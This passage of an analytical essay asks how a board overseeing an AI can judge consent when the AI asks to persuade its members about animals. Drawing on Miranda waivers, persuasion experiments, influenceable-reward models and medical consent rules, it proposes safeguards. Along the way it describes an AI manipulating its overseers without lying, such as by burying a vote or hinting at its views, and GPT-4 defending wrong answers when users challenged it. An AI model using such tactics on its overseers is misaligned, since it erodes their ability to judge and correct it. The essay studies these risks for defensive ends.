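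An AI could do all of this without saying anything false. It could list the hearing as item six of nine, between the minutes and the budget, and describe the vote as a procedural step required before it can answer the members' questions about animals. A member who had become curious might then vote yes just to hear the answers.

The asker may not need to make a request. Leo and White discuss a 1994 Massachusetts case in which a seventeen-year-old had invoked his rights to silence and a lawyer, and his father had told him not to talk. About four hours after the arrest, a detective came to his cell and told him that she had heard the victim's account, that she knew he did not want to discuss the case, and that she would be willing to listen if he changed his mind. He waived his rights and incriminated himself. The court held that she had only expressed her availability, but Leo and White consider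 her remarks a powerful inducement, partly because she did not seem to need his statement. An AI could similarly mention in passing that it has a view about animals and would never raise it uninvited, then wait for the board to ask.

Courts have mostly judged such waivers by how the police behaved. In one case, an agent told a suspect that he would lose his chance to cooperate if he asked for a lawyer. The appeals court threw out the waiver because the agent's statement was false, but noted that trickery does not automatically make a waiver involuntary. In a later case, the same court accepted a waiver from a man after an agent told him, truthfully, that the agent could not answer questions about the case until he signed. Distinguishing true statements from false ones makes sense as a way to discipline the police, but it is a poor measure of how much a waiver owes to the asker, because a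 true statement can move a suspect as much as a false one.

### What the waiver rate leaves open

The 78 percent includes suspects who had their own reasons to talk, so it is not the share whom the police talked into waiving. Many detectives told Leo that guilty suspects waive because they hope to fool the police and go home. An innocent suspect may think he has nothing to hide, and a frightened one may just want to get the conversation over with. The estimate that opened this section needs a rate for each of two askers, and observing police stations supplies only one.

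Ferreira, Curran and Meissner (2026), in *The Miranda waiver literature*, combined 32 estimates of waiver rates from 29 studies with 6,204 participants. They confirmed that suspects waive their rights more often than they invoke them, and that few invoke them after waiving. Innocent suspects, juveniles and people without a felony record were more likely to waive them. The tactics police used to administer the warning appeared to make no difference.

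This is the best evidence against blaming the waivers on skilled delivery. If a bored officer reading from a card gets as many waivers as a charming one, charm explains little. But both are police officers, and the suspect is in custody either way, so comparing their styles cannot show how many suspects would have waived if someone with no stake had asked, or if the law had required them to speak to a lawyer first. The warnings can fail even if the officer's manner is not the reason, and Kassin and colleagues (2025), in an updated scientific review of false confessions, still list Miranda's failure as a safeguard among the problems innocent suspects face.

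Ferreira and colleagues also found that field data agree better with studies of how people behave when they have to decide than with studies that ask people to respond to a written scenario. This fits the phone experiments. A board should therefore be wary of predicting its response to the AI by asking its members to imagine the situation.

### How strong AI persuasion is

The AI's request contains arguments as well as social pressure, so the estimate also depends on how much better an AI argues than the ordinary person who might have asked instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, collects experiments that compare the two. In one with almost 26,000 participants, short texts by AI moved people's agreement with policy positions by 9 percentage points, and texts by humans moved it by 8. In another,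 AI propaganda moved readers by 21 points and real covert propaganda by 23. The AI had a clear advantage in a study of trivia questions, where conversations with it changed people's beliefs by 17 points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, and that it can match experts in written text. Conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 17 points, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

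These figures do not convert directly into votes. Suppose that a member agrees to a hearing when her support for it is above 50 on a scale of 100. A push of 9 points changes her vote if she starts at 45, but not if she starts at 20. The same push could decide a closely divided vote and have no effect on a board already firmly for or against the hearing. If an ordinary asker would have pushed her 8 points, only the last point is due to the AI.

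The chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues, which changed people's judgments of how immoral various misdeeds were, suggests larger effects on values, but the evidence is limited. The researchers recruited the 53 participants, whose average age was about 23, through the University of Hong Kong, and only 47 came back after two weeks. The finding that people became stricter rests on 26 participants, because the others had rated none of the relevant misdeeds mildly enough for the chatbot to push them in that direction.

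The effect also did not carry over consistently to how much punishment people thought the misdeeds deserved. The chatbot shifted those ratings slightly, and the overall shift was gone two weeks later, though people it had pushed toward strictness favored harsher punishments by then. A board member might likewise come to say that animals matter more without judging the AI's work any differently.

Participants rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, but the neutral chatbot discussed topics other than morality, so the two ratings were for different kinds of conversation. The ratings still show that people can change their moral judgments after talking to a chatbot they don't consider especially convincing.

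### Asking the AI hard questions

The board in the example questions the AI before it votes. A study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees suggests that this precaution can backfire. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh reports that the consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

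When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. It defended its recommendation in these ways even when the recommendation was wrong. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, said that the consultants' attempts to check the model had triggered the persuasion.

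Some of this may be less sinister than it sounds. People who ask for a justification should expect one, and an adviser who gave up a correct answer at the first objection would be useless. To show that the model was selling its answers rather than explaining them, we would want to know whether it defended wrong answers as firmly as right ones, and how often the consultants gave in. Walsh's article gives no figures for either. GPT-4 is also several generations older than the models of late 2026, which may respond to challenges differently.

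The study still gives the board a reason to separate getting information about the hearing from testing whether the AI's account of it is true. A question-and-answer session combines the two. The AI can provide the information, but if members test its account by asking the AI to defend it, every question gives the AI another chance to persuade them. The researchers therefore recommend checking facts outside the chat.

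### The case that AI is not unusually persuasive

A skeptic can accept all these experiments and still think the board has little to fear. The AI's advantage over human writers is often a point or two. Tailoring a message to its reader added about 3 points in some studies that Bengio and colleagues cite and little or nothing in others. One study found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it only about 1.8 points more persuasive. Little systematic evidence shows that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better than human writing in those settings. Delivering a message to people usually costs more than writing it. People also have more to lose from changing their minds in real life than in an experiment, and they hear from others who disagree.

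Some of these points do not apply to the board, because an AI that writes its overseers' reports can easily reach them and may be the only party that has prepared anything on the subject. Other points do apply, because the members have a real decision to make and colleagues who can argue back. One determined opponent among them may undo much of what a well-written request achieved.

The small average effects also come from models that were already aging in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published their review. They note that developers can make a model more persuasive by training it on feedback about whether it convinced people. A board that relied on the averages would be assuming that its AI resembles the models studied, but the concern is about an AI that reasons better than its overseers.

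These experiments measured how far an AI moved people on the subject itself, but none measured whether an AI that first asks permission to persuade gets a yes more often than a person would. This is a larger gap in the evidence, and it affects the skeptic as much as the alarmist. Agreeing to listen is easier than changing one's mind, so a weak push might be enough. But being asked for permission also tells people that persuasion is coming, which may put them on guard. A board could learn more about itself from a small trial comparing two askers.

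### What outsiders and consenters can each judge

A reviewer's feeling that the board could easily have refused is weak evidence that it could. The reviewer will probably start with the transcript and conclude that anyone could have said no, because it shows a courteous request, an explicit right to refuse and no penalty for refusing. But the predictors in the phone experiments had met the experimenter and were sitting in the laboratory, and they still underestimated compliance by about 70 percentage points. Power may make such errors worse, since Sommers and Bohns cite research in which people who felt powerful were worse at taking another person's point of view. The gap may be smaller for written requests to a committee, but that would not make the reviewer's feeling strong evidence.

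The board's record of refusals is more useful, if someone reads it carefully. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1996, a police officer had carried out 786 consent searches in one year without a refusal. Justice Scalia said that success did not make the method unlawful. Justice Stevens thought so many people were unlikely to act against their own interests unless they believed they had to. Both points apply to a board that has approved everything its AI asked for. The requests may all have been good, or the board may have felt it had to agree. The reviewer should therefore look for requests that turned out badly and check whether the board hesitated over them. If it approved those just as readily, its yes to the hearing is weak evidence that the hearing is a good idea.

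The members' own accounts can reveal some kinds of influence better than others, and social pressure is one that people do notice. In the first phone experiment, people who had faced the request rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, while predictors had expected 4.1. So when a member says she felt cornered, her account is evidence of pressure that an outsider could easily miss.

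Her assurance that the AI did not sway her is weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30 percent detected the bias. Suppose the chance that the AI's skill swayed the member is 50 percent, and people notice such influence 30 percent of the time. If she reports that she noticed nothing, the chance that it swayed her falls only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41 percent. This assumes that nobody reports influence that was not there. If some people do, the figure is higher. A record of how she meant to vote before the AI contacted her would be better evidence, but someone would have to ask her in time.

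## Deciding when to take consent and whose approval counts

A later answer is usually better informed, but the AI has usually influenced it more. If a board member gives her view before the AI has raised the subject of animals, the AI's skill hasn't affected her answer, but she also hasn't heard any of the case. A month into the hearing she would know far more, but some of her knowledge, and perhaps some of her values, would have come from the AI.

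If the member is asked for consent before contact, she answers with the values she brought to the board. The AI has not influenced those values on this subject, though years of its reports may have shaped how far she trusts it. If she is asked during the exchange, she has already heard the request and perhaps sat through several sessions, so the AI has influenced what she knows and what she is curious about. If she is asked afterwards, she has heard every argument, but she judges the exchange by standards it may have changed.

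### A model of someone whose values change

Developers usually train an AI as if people's preferences stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices made in steps: an AI acts, the situation changes, and a reward function scores the result. Their version adds a person whose scoring can also change. It has five parts:

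- S, the possible situations
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′
- Rθ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state θ gives to that step

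The AI can influence the person because its action affects her next cognitive state as well as the next situation. Since she may score the same step differently in different states, someone has to decide which of her scores count.

In the main example, an AI can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. His scores depend on which state he is in.

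| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | +100 |

One way to add up the scores is the real-time objective, in which Bob judges each step as he is at that step:

Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

H is the number of steps the AI plans for. If it always shows Bob conspiracy theories, the first step scores −100 and every later one +100, which adds up to 100H − 200. If it always does nothing, the total is 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing the theories scores 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing the theories scores 100, and over ten the scores are 100 and 800. An AI that plans for more than two steps therefore does best by converting Bob at once, although he objects strongly at the time.

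Saying that the AI did Bob a favor because the converted Bob is so pleased assumes that the two Bobs' scores measure the same thing and should be added together. Carroll and colleagues doubt this. The natural Bob could prevent his conversion by making his objection larger as the plan gets longer, but the converted Bob could then inflate his enthusiasm to match, and the escalation would never end.

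The initial objective uses only the scores of the person at the start:

Σ Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

Under Bob's starting preferences, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −1,000 and ten steps of doing nothing score +100, so the AI leaves the natural Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him one under the same rule. If he recovered and asked not to see any more of this material, the AI would convert him again, because it still uses his starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not solve the problem, since he will probably say that he likes things as they are.

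Starting values can also lead someone into a life he comes to hate. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

For the board, asking permission again before every session is like the real-time objective, and treating a vote taken before contact as final is like the initial objective. The parallel is loose because the objectives are used to score outcomes, while consent authorizes an act.

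### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count.

| Whose judgment counts | What the AI does to the natural Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each step (real-time) | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end (final) | Converts him | Gives no weight to earlier objections |
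| The person at the start (initial) | Leaves him alone | Locks in starting values |
| The person as she would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improvement through the AI, and can still permit bad influence |
| The person at each step, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Leaves him alone | May permit little beyond inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still permits harmful influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
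| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must find the AI at least as good as its absence | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

They conclude that all eight rules either tend toward undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

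The same scores can describe a case in which influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other AI to leave Bob alone, even though the two cases are mathematically the same. The board therefore cannot tell from its members' ratings alone whether a hearing would be more like exercise or a conspiracy theory.

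Bob and Diana have no direct way to say how they feel about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding such meta-preferences to the model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses them to limit what an AI may do for someone's well-being, including how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs. A vote on the hearing expresses a meta-preference rather than a view about animals, so taking it in advance need not freeze the members' values as the initial objective does.

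### Approval after the hearing

Suppose eight of the ten members say after the hearing that they are glad it took place. Their approval after the fact corresponds to the final objective, under which converting Bob is the better choice even when there is only one step. The converted Bob scores that step at +100, while the unconverted Bob would score inaction at +10. Bob's original score of −100 for being converted isn't counted, because by the end he no longer judges it that way.

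Governments face a similar problem when they nudge people by changing how they present options without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) imagines a man who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he adopted, so the nudge passes the test. The test counts only the judgment he would make with unlimited time to reflect and no biases, but he would still approve, because loving his child is not a bias.

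Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that people may be happy with such life-changing decisions whichever way they choose. A board might be content if it held the hearing and also if it refused, so its contentment would be little evidence of which decision was better.

An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the persuasion. Pettigrew considers this but finds a problem with it, and instead proposes a test based on the combined utilities of a person's different selves. Board members can be asked twice, because a member can approve of a hearing before she agrees with its conclusion. But the second approval adds little if the hearing would have produced it anyway.

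Philosophers also disagree about whether approval given afterwards can authorize anything. Eric Chwang argues that it can, as a natural extension of consent given beforehand, and that it might justify research on emergency patients whom nobody could ask in time. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, responds with the case of a patient who agrees to have his broken nose repaired but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon correctly predicts that the patient would love a new nose and gives him one despite his refusal. Sun thinks the surgeon seriously wronged the patient, however pleased the patient is.

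### What chatbot users regret

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, provides some evidence of how users rate conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers used AI models to look for signs of this potential in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

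The pattern changed when the transcript showed that the distortion had actually happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of those in the December sample kept believing them. Others had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, and many of them regretted it, some writing "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below average for distorted actions and distorted value judgments.

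This contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers identified distorted actions and value judgments partly by looking for regret, so low ratings are expected. They also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted something later and never told the chatbot. They found no confirmed case of distorted value judgment in the December sample, perhaps only because such users did not notice the distortion or did not mention it.

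Still, the difference makes sense, because the people who regretted a message could compare it with how they normally speak to someone they love, a standard the AI had not changed. A person who has accepted a conspiracy theory judges the conversation by her new beliefs. A board whose values have changed would likewise judge the hearing by its new values, so its lack of regret is weak evidence that the hearing went well. A member's regret deserves more weight because she feels it despite everything the AI said to her. The board should ask its members afterwards, but mainly to find complaints.

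### Permission given in advance

Advance directives let people make medical decisions on behalf of their later selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes them as instructions that patients leave in case they lose the capacity to decide about their own care. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells a case discussed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Margo had advanced dementia, and a medical student who knew her called her "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing everything but palliative treatment if she ever developed dementia. He thinks her carers should follow it.

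In *Advance Care Planning*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would limit such directives because people often lack the information to make them well, predict poorly what life with dementia will be like, and may harm the person they become. The first two problems also affect the board. Before contact, its members do not know the arguments and cannot easily predict what it would be like to find them convincing. The AI could tell them more, but only by contacting them.

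Some philosophers go further and deny that the earlier person has any authority. Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* discusses the view that someone is no longer the same person once dementia has cut every important link of memory and personality. This objection hardly applies to a board member who comes to care about animals, since she keeps her memories and most of her character.

The dispute over changed values is a closer parallel. The ethicist Karin Jongsma argues that carers should not defer to values that a patient acquired through dementia, because the disease caused them and the patient did not choose them. *The problem of value change* (2024) replies that if patients can still value things, their present values deserve respect however they acquired them. If this is right, values that the AI gave the board would count like any others, and the members' approval afterwards would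 regain much of its force.

But the AI gains if the board treats its own new values as authoritative, whereas Margo's disease gains nothing when her carers respect the values it caused. The board therefore has a reason to examine how its values arose that Margo's carers lack. Doubting the new values also risks much less for the board. Margo could die if her carers followed her earlier instructions, while a board that keeps to its earlier limit loses only some sessions with the AI.

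That limit also restricts only the AI. If the members agreed in advance to four sessions and now want ten, they can still read about animals elsewhere, argue with each other or visit a farm. A cap therefore binds their later selves much less than a medical directive does. But a promise to sit through all ten sessions would bind a member even after she stopped consenting.

Sun examines consent given in advance through the case of Jessica, who went rope swinging with her boyfriend. Beforehand, she told him to push her if she could not bring herself to jump. On the edge of the cliff she begged him not to, but he pushed her, and she was glad afterwards. Sun argues that he wronged her, because her refusal withdrew her earlier consent. Even if Jessica had learned everything about rope swings beforehand, she might still not have known how she would feel at the edge.

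Sun's conclusion covers only consent to having others touch or control one's body, partly because she thinks bodily integrity needs special protection. But her point about missing information does not depend on the body, and it applies at least as well to a hearing whose effects the members cannot foresee. A board that made its rules before the AI existed would be better protected from the AI's influence, but it would know even less about what it was deciding.

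### Asking along the way

A member asked for consent during the hearing has some of the information she lacked beforehand. After three sessions, she knows how the AI argues and whether she feels pressed. But repeated consent can allow a large change made in small steps. As an invented example, suppose she starts by giving animals a weight of 10 on a scale of 100, and each weekly session adds 5. She always regards another 5 points as reasonable, so she agrees every week and reaches 60 after ten sessions, although before the hearing she would have agreed to go no higher than 25.

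A limit measured from her starting point would stop the AI after the third session, when she reaches 25, while weekly consent never stops it. A good course in ethics might move a student just as far, so the size of the change doesn't make 60 wrong. The purpose of the limit should be to make the board pause and look at what is happening, not to return its members to 10.

A pause works better than relying on members to object. Sun discusses the philosopher Tom Dougherty's variation on the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song could not lure him to his death. Ordinary Sirens drive him mad, so the crew may ignore his pleas to be untied. Dougherty's "Subtle Sirens" leave him calm and rational but permanently change what he wants, and Dougherty thinks the crew must then untie him. If an AI succeeded in persuading the board, the result would probably look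 like the second case, with members politely asking for more sessions, giving good reasons and showing no distress.

### Change that people steer themselves

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, suggests judging how a person's values change instead of choosing which version of the person should judge the change. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person determines it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, Daniel suspects that jazz has value he cannot yet hear, so he spends weeks listening and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not. A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley jazz videos until he is obsessed, and his case is less clear.

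The board might contain all three. A member who has wanted to discuss animals for years resembles Daniel, if she can choose what to read and when to stop. A member who had no interest in the subject until the AI began to mention it resembles Finley. A member the AI had worked on until she could no longer consider an objection would be closer to Elsa. The board can investigate some of this without asking members whether they are happy with their new views. It can check who chose the material, whether members heard from critics, and whether anyone who tried to slow the process succeeded. These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a skilled persuader could still have prompted a member's initial curiosity.

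One reader argued to Ammann that people might reasonably accept a change they cannot stop halfway, just as they may be safer crossing a hanging bridge if they cannot stop in the middle. Ammann saw the appeal of this but worried that nobody knows what a wiser version of a person would accept. She admits that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out.

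Ammann also warns that blocking legitimate changes in people's values wrongs them. A society that systematically kept its members from exploring new values would take away part of their freedom to shape their own lives. She thinks AI could do this without forbidding anything. Explicit measures of what people value direct their attention to whatever the measures capture, as grades can draw students away from curiosity. An AI that serves such measures very efficiently makes it harder for people to notice what the measures leave out.

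A board that refuses the hearing is therefore still influenced by the AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a model to describe a "trust trap", in which an assistant that closely matches a user's existing preferences earns her trust, and her reliance on it then holds her to those preferences. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) offers some real-world evidence that chatbots and their users reinforce each other's beliefs, reporting sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. The timing fits the hypothesis, but other changes might explain the drops. If the AI keeps writing reports that treat animals as the board always has, it may entrench the old values, and no one will have consented to that either.

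The members may nevertheless refuse. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people have a right not to undergo experiences that would transform their core values, even if the change would make them better off. He presents it alongside a right described by the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, the right to find out who one will become by choosing such an experience. Silver concedes that morality may require people to give up the right to stay as they are. If the AI is correct about animals, the board may owe them a hearing, but each member would still decide whether to give up that right. Seven members can agree to spend the board's time on the hearing, but they probably cannot waive that right for the three who voted no.

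### Terms for a limited permission

The board can combine a vote before contact with a right to stop along the way. For example, it could let the AI present four written reports on farmed animals over four weeks, but only to members who have individually agreed to read them. The AI could answer questions about the reports but not raise related subjects, such as the board's powers. Before the first report, each member would write down how far she expects her views to move and what kind of change would alarm her.

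The permission should also leave the board's standard for judging the AI unchanged. If members decide that animals deserve more weight, they can change the standard in a separate vote after the permission has ended. In Bob's example, this postpones the +100s that made converting him worthwhile. It would not remove every motive to convert members, since an AI that simply wanted animals to matter more would still gain from doing so.

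The permission should expire automatically after four weeks. If stopping the AI required a vote, members it had persuaded could keep the hearing going indefinitely. The board should treat an extension as a new request and consider it alongside the members' earlier notes. A short break in contact would not restore their old views, since the changes in people's moral views in the chatbot experiments were still present two weeks later. The notes would at least let members see how much their views have changed.

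Withdrawing consent should be easier than giving it. Sun defends this asymmetry for consent to what is done to one's body, arguing that acting without someone's valid consent wrongs her, while holding back after she has consented usually does not. A member should be able to stop reading at any time without giving a reason, and the AI should not ask her to reconsider. The board might also let three of its ten members suspend the whole hearing, even though starting it took a majority.

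A member who withdraws cannot choose to forget what the AI has already told her, so the order of the reports matters. If the AI begins with facts that members can check and ends with its arguments about what people owe animals, members can leave before they hear the part most likely to change their values.

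## Having an independent person ask

If the AI itself asks the board to agree to these terms, it can use its persuasive skill on the request, however tight the terms are. The board could instead use an independent asker, a person with no stake in the answer who makes the request in the AI's place. Medicine has the most experience with this arrangement, because doctors who run studies often want to enroll their own patients.

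### The rule for patients who depend on the researcher

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki sets out ethical principles for medical research on people. It normally lets the researching physician ask for consent herself, once she has made sure that the person understands the study. Paragraph 27 makes an exception when a potential participant depends on the researchers or may consent under duress. Researchers must then be "particularly cautious", and an "appropriately qualified individual" who is independent of the relationship must seek the consent. *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024) compares this wording, adopted in 2024, with the 2013 version, which mentioned only physicians and required the individual to be "completely" independent.

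The rule requires the person asking to be independent of the relationship, but not necessarily of the study. A nurse who has never met the patient seems to qualify even if the study pays her salary.

Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden (2014), in *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent*, explain why guidelines treat dependent patients separately. Patients who rely on a physician for treatment may fear that refusing will disappoint him or lead to worse care. Even if the physician threatens nothing, the relationship alone may lead patients to join a trial, according to *Physician Recruitment of Patients to Non-Therapeutic Oncology Clinical Trials*.

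The board has authority over the AI, so its members have less to fear from refusing, but they may still depend on it. If the AI has prepared their briefings for years, they are used to acting on its recommendations, and its request for a hearing may feel like another recommendation.

### How the safeguard fails

Dekking and colleagues examined eight guidelines meant to protect dependent patients. Some have another person ask for consent, some require the physician to tell patients they may refuse without penalty, and two do both.

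The independent person is usually a research nurse, who may want patients to consent as much as the physician does. Studies set recruitment targets, and her job may depend on meeting them. She often looks after the patients she enrolls, so they can come to depend on her too and find it hard to withdraw. If the physician or the hospital appointed her, patients may regard her as part of the physician's team.

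The physician also usually learns the answer, because he has to know which of his patients are in the study. So a patient who would agree only to avoid disappointing him still has that reason to agree when the nurse asks.

Telling patients about their rights may not convince them that their own consent is voluntary. Dekking and colleagues discuss an HIV trial in Haiti whose participants understood the study well, including that it was voluntary. Even so, 11 percent gave answers suggesting that their own consent was not voluntary, such as that a volunteer makes an irreversible commitment to stay in the study.

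Dekking and colleagues propose dividing the work among three people. The physician may explain the study, especially if it is too specialized for a nurse to explain. A research nurse or an equally qualified colleague then asks for consent and stresses that the patient is free to refuse. A counselor, who could be a specially trained nurse from another department, looks after the patient's interests. The counselor attends the discussions if the patient wants and helps the patient choose in line with the patient's own goals. The physician and the research nurse both disclose what they stand to gain from the study.

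Dekking and colleagues had not tested this proposal, and they say researchers still need to find out whether patients feel pressured by their own physicians. They also expect many hospitals to have trouble training enough counselors, though a board of ten would need only one or two.

On the board, the AI would supply the information, the asker would put the question to the members, and someone else would advise them, as a lawyer might advise a client before she signs. The asker and the adviser should be different people because an adviser has to be free to tell a member to vote no, and an asker who did that would be taking a side.

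### The case for letting the doctor ask

When a physician asks her own patients to join her study, researchers call it dual-role consent. Morain, Joffe and Largent, in *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent* (2019), examine three objections to it. The physician's duties to the patient and to the study may conflict, the patient may not feel free to refuse, and the patient may mistake research for treatment. They accept that these objections have merit in some circumstances, but argue that the closer a study is to usual care, the more acceptable it is for the patient's own doctor to ask, and that sometimes she is the better choice. A trial comparing two drugs she already prescribes might be an example. American regulations do not prohibit physicians from asking their own patients, Menikoff notes in *How Conducting “Usual Care” Research Might Affect Obtaining Consent*,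 and review boards may use their discretion.

By the same reasoning, the AI could make routine requests itself, such as asking to change the format of its reports, but a hearing meant to change the board's values is far from routine.

Morain, Barlevy and colleagues (2023), in *Physician-Investigator, Research Coordinator, and Patient Perspectives on Dual-Role Consent in Oncology*, interviewed 15 physicians who conducted cancer research, 13 research coordinators and 15 patients at one American cancer center. Interviewees thought dual-role consent helped patients understand a study and made them more likely to agree, but could also make their consent less voluntary. Physicians know the treatment and often know the patient. One coordinator said patients "don't believe me until the physician says it", even when the information is the same. Another compared patients to children who do not want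 to disappoint their parents.

Most of the patients said they would be comfortable declining, even if it might be awkward. In the phone experiments, however, people who only imagined a request greatly overestimated how often they would refuse, which is a reason to discount the patients' answers. Most of these patients had also joined a trial before and thought highly of their doctors. The interviews recorded opinions about what patients understand but didn't test their understanding.

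All but one of the 43 interviewees opposed a ban on dual-role consent. The exception was a surgeon who thought the difference in power was too great. Nearly all the physicians and coordinators preferred to share the work. The physician introduces the study and answers medical questions, and then a coordinator explains the practical demands and reminds the patient of her rights. One physician thought patients find it easier to refuse someone who works for the doctor than to refuse the doctor.

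It matters whether the persuader or the independent person speaks first. Morain and colleagues found that interviewees wanted the physician to speak to patients first, because patients who trust their physician are more willing to discuss research. The physician may therefore have persuaded the patient before the coordinator comes in. Similarly, an AI that opened the discussion could persuade the board before the independent person asked for consent.

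### Whether the asker changes the answer

A few medical studies have compared the consent that different askers obtain.

| Decision | Askers compared | Agreed | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a prostate cancer trial | Nurse or surgeon | 67% or 71% | Random assignment of 150 men |
| Donating a relative's organs | Clinician with a transplant coordinator, or clinical team alone | 57 of 100 or 62 of 101 | Random assignment of 201 relatives |
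| Donating a relative's organs | Hospital with specially trained nurses, or two hospitals without | 57.6%, or 34.6% and 39.4% | Different hospitals |
| Donating a relative's organs | Specialist nurse present or absent | 63% or 9% | UK audit of 2,911 families, 2024–25 |

The first two rows deserve the most weight because the person asking was assigned at random. In ProtecT, a UK trial of treatments for localized prostate cancer, men saw either a nurse or a surgeon at the appointment where they decided whether to join. The result is compatible with anything from an 11-point advantage for nurses to a 19-point advantage for surgeons, so it rules out only a large difference. ProtecT also prepared its nurses thoroughly. *Exploring treatment preferences facilitated recruitment to randomized controlled trials* describes their training, feedback, and a checklist of points to cover, including the right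 to refuse or take time to decide.

The studies in the second and third rows both appear in *Interventions aimed at healthcare professionals to increase the number of organ donors*, a systematic review. In the randomized trial, bringing in a transplant coordinator did not increase consent. The hospital with trained nurses did much better than the other two, but hospitals differ in many ways besides who asks.

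The most striking figures, and the hardest to interpret, come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025). Of the 239 conversations without a specialist nurse, 30 took place only to confirm that the patient had registered an objection, and in another 18 the family had already declined. If none of those 48 families agreed, excluding them raises the consent rate only from 9 percent to about 11 percent. But staff may also have gone ahead without a nurse when they expected a refusal. The randomized trial gives some reason to suspect this, though it tested a different arrangement many years earlier.

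*An Integrated Psychosocial Model of Relatives' Decision About Deceased Organ Donation (IMROD)* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish whether specialists or treating staff generally obtain more consent. Some studies found that families agreed more often when they had never met the person asking, and others when they already knew that person. Specialists communicate well, but families may suspect them of caring only about the donation.

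There is less evidence about whether an independent person improves understanding. In *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials*, Joffe, Cook and colleagues surveyed people who had joined cancer treatment trials. Participants scored slightly higher on questions about their trial if a nurse had been present, according to CancerNetwork's *Simplified forms can reduce anxiety and increase patient satisfaction*. Clinics that brought in a nurse may also have explained the trials better in other ways.

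None of these studies compared a persuader with someone neutral, because the nurses, surgeons and coordinators all worked for organizations that wanted people to agree. A neutral asker might be worth having even if she got as many yeses as the AI. She is there to make the members' answers depend more on the merits of the hearing, and two askers can get the same number of yeses from different people for different reasons.

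### Choosing the board's asker

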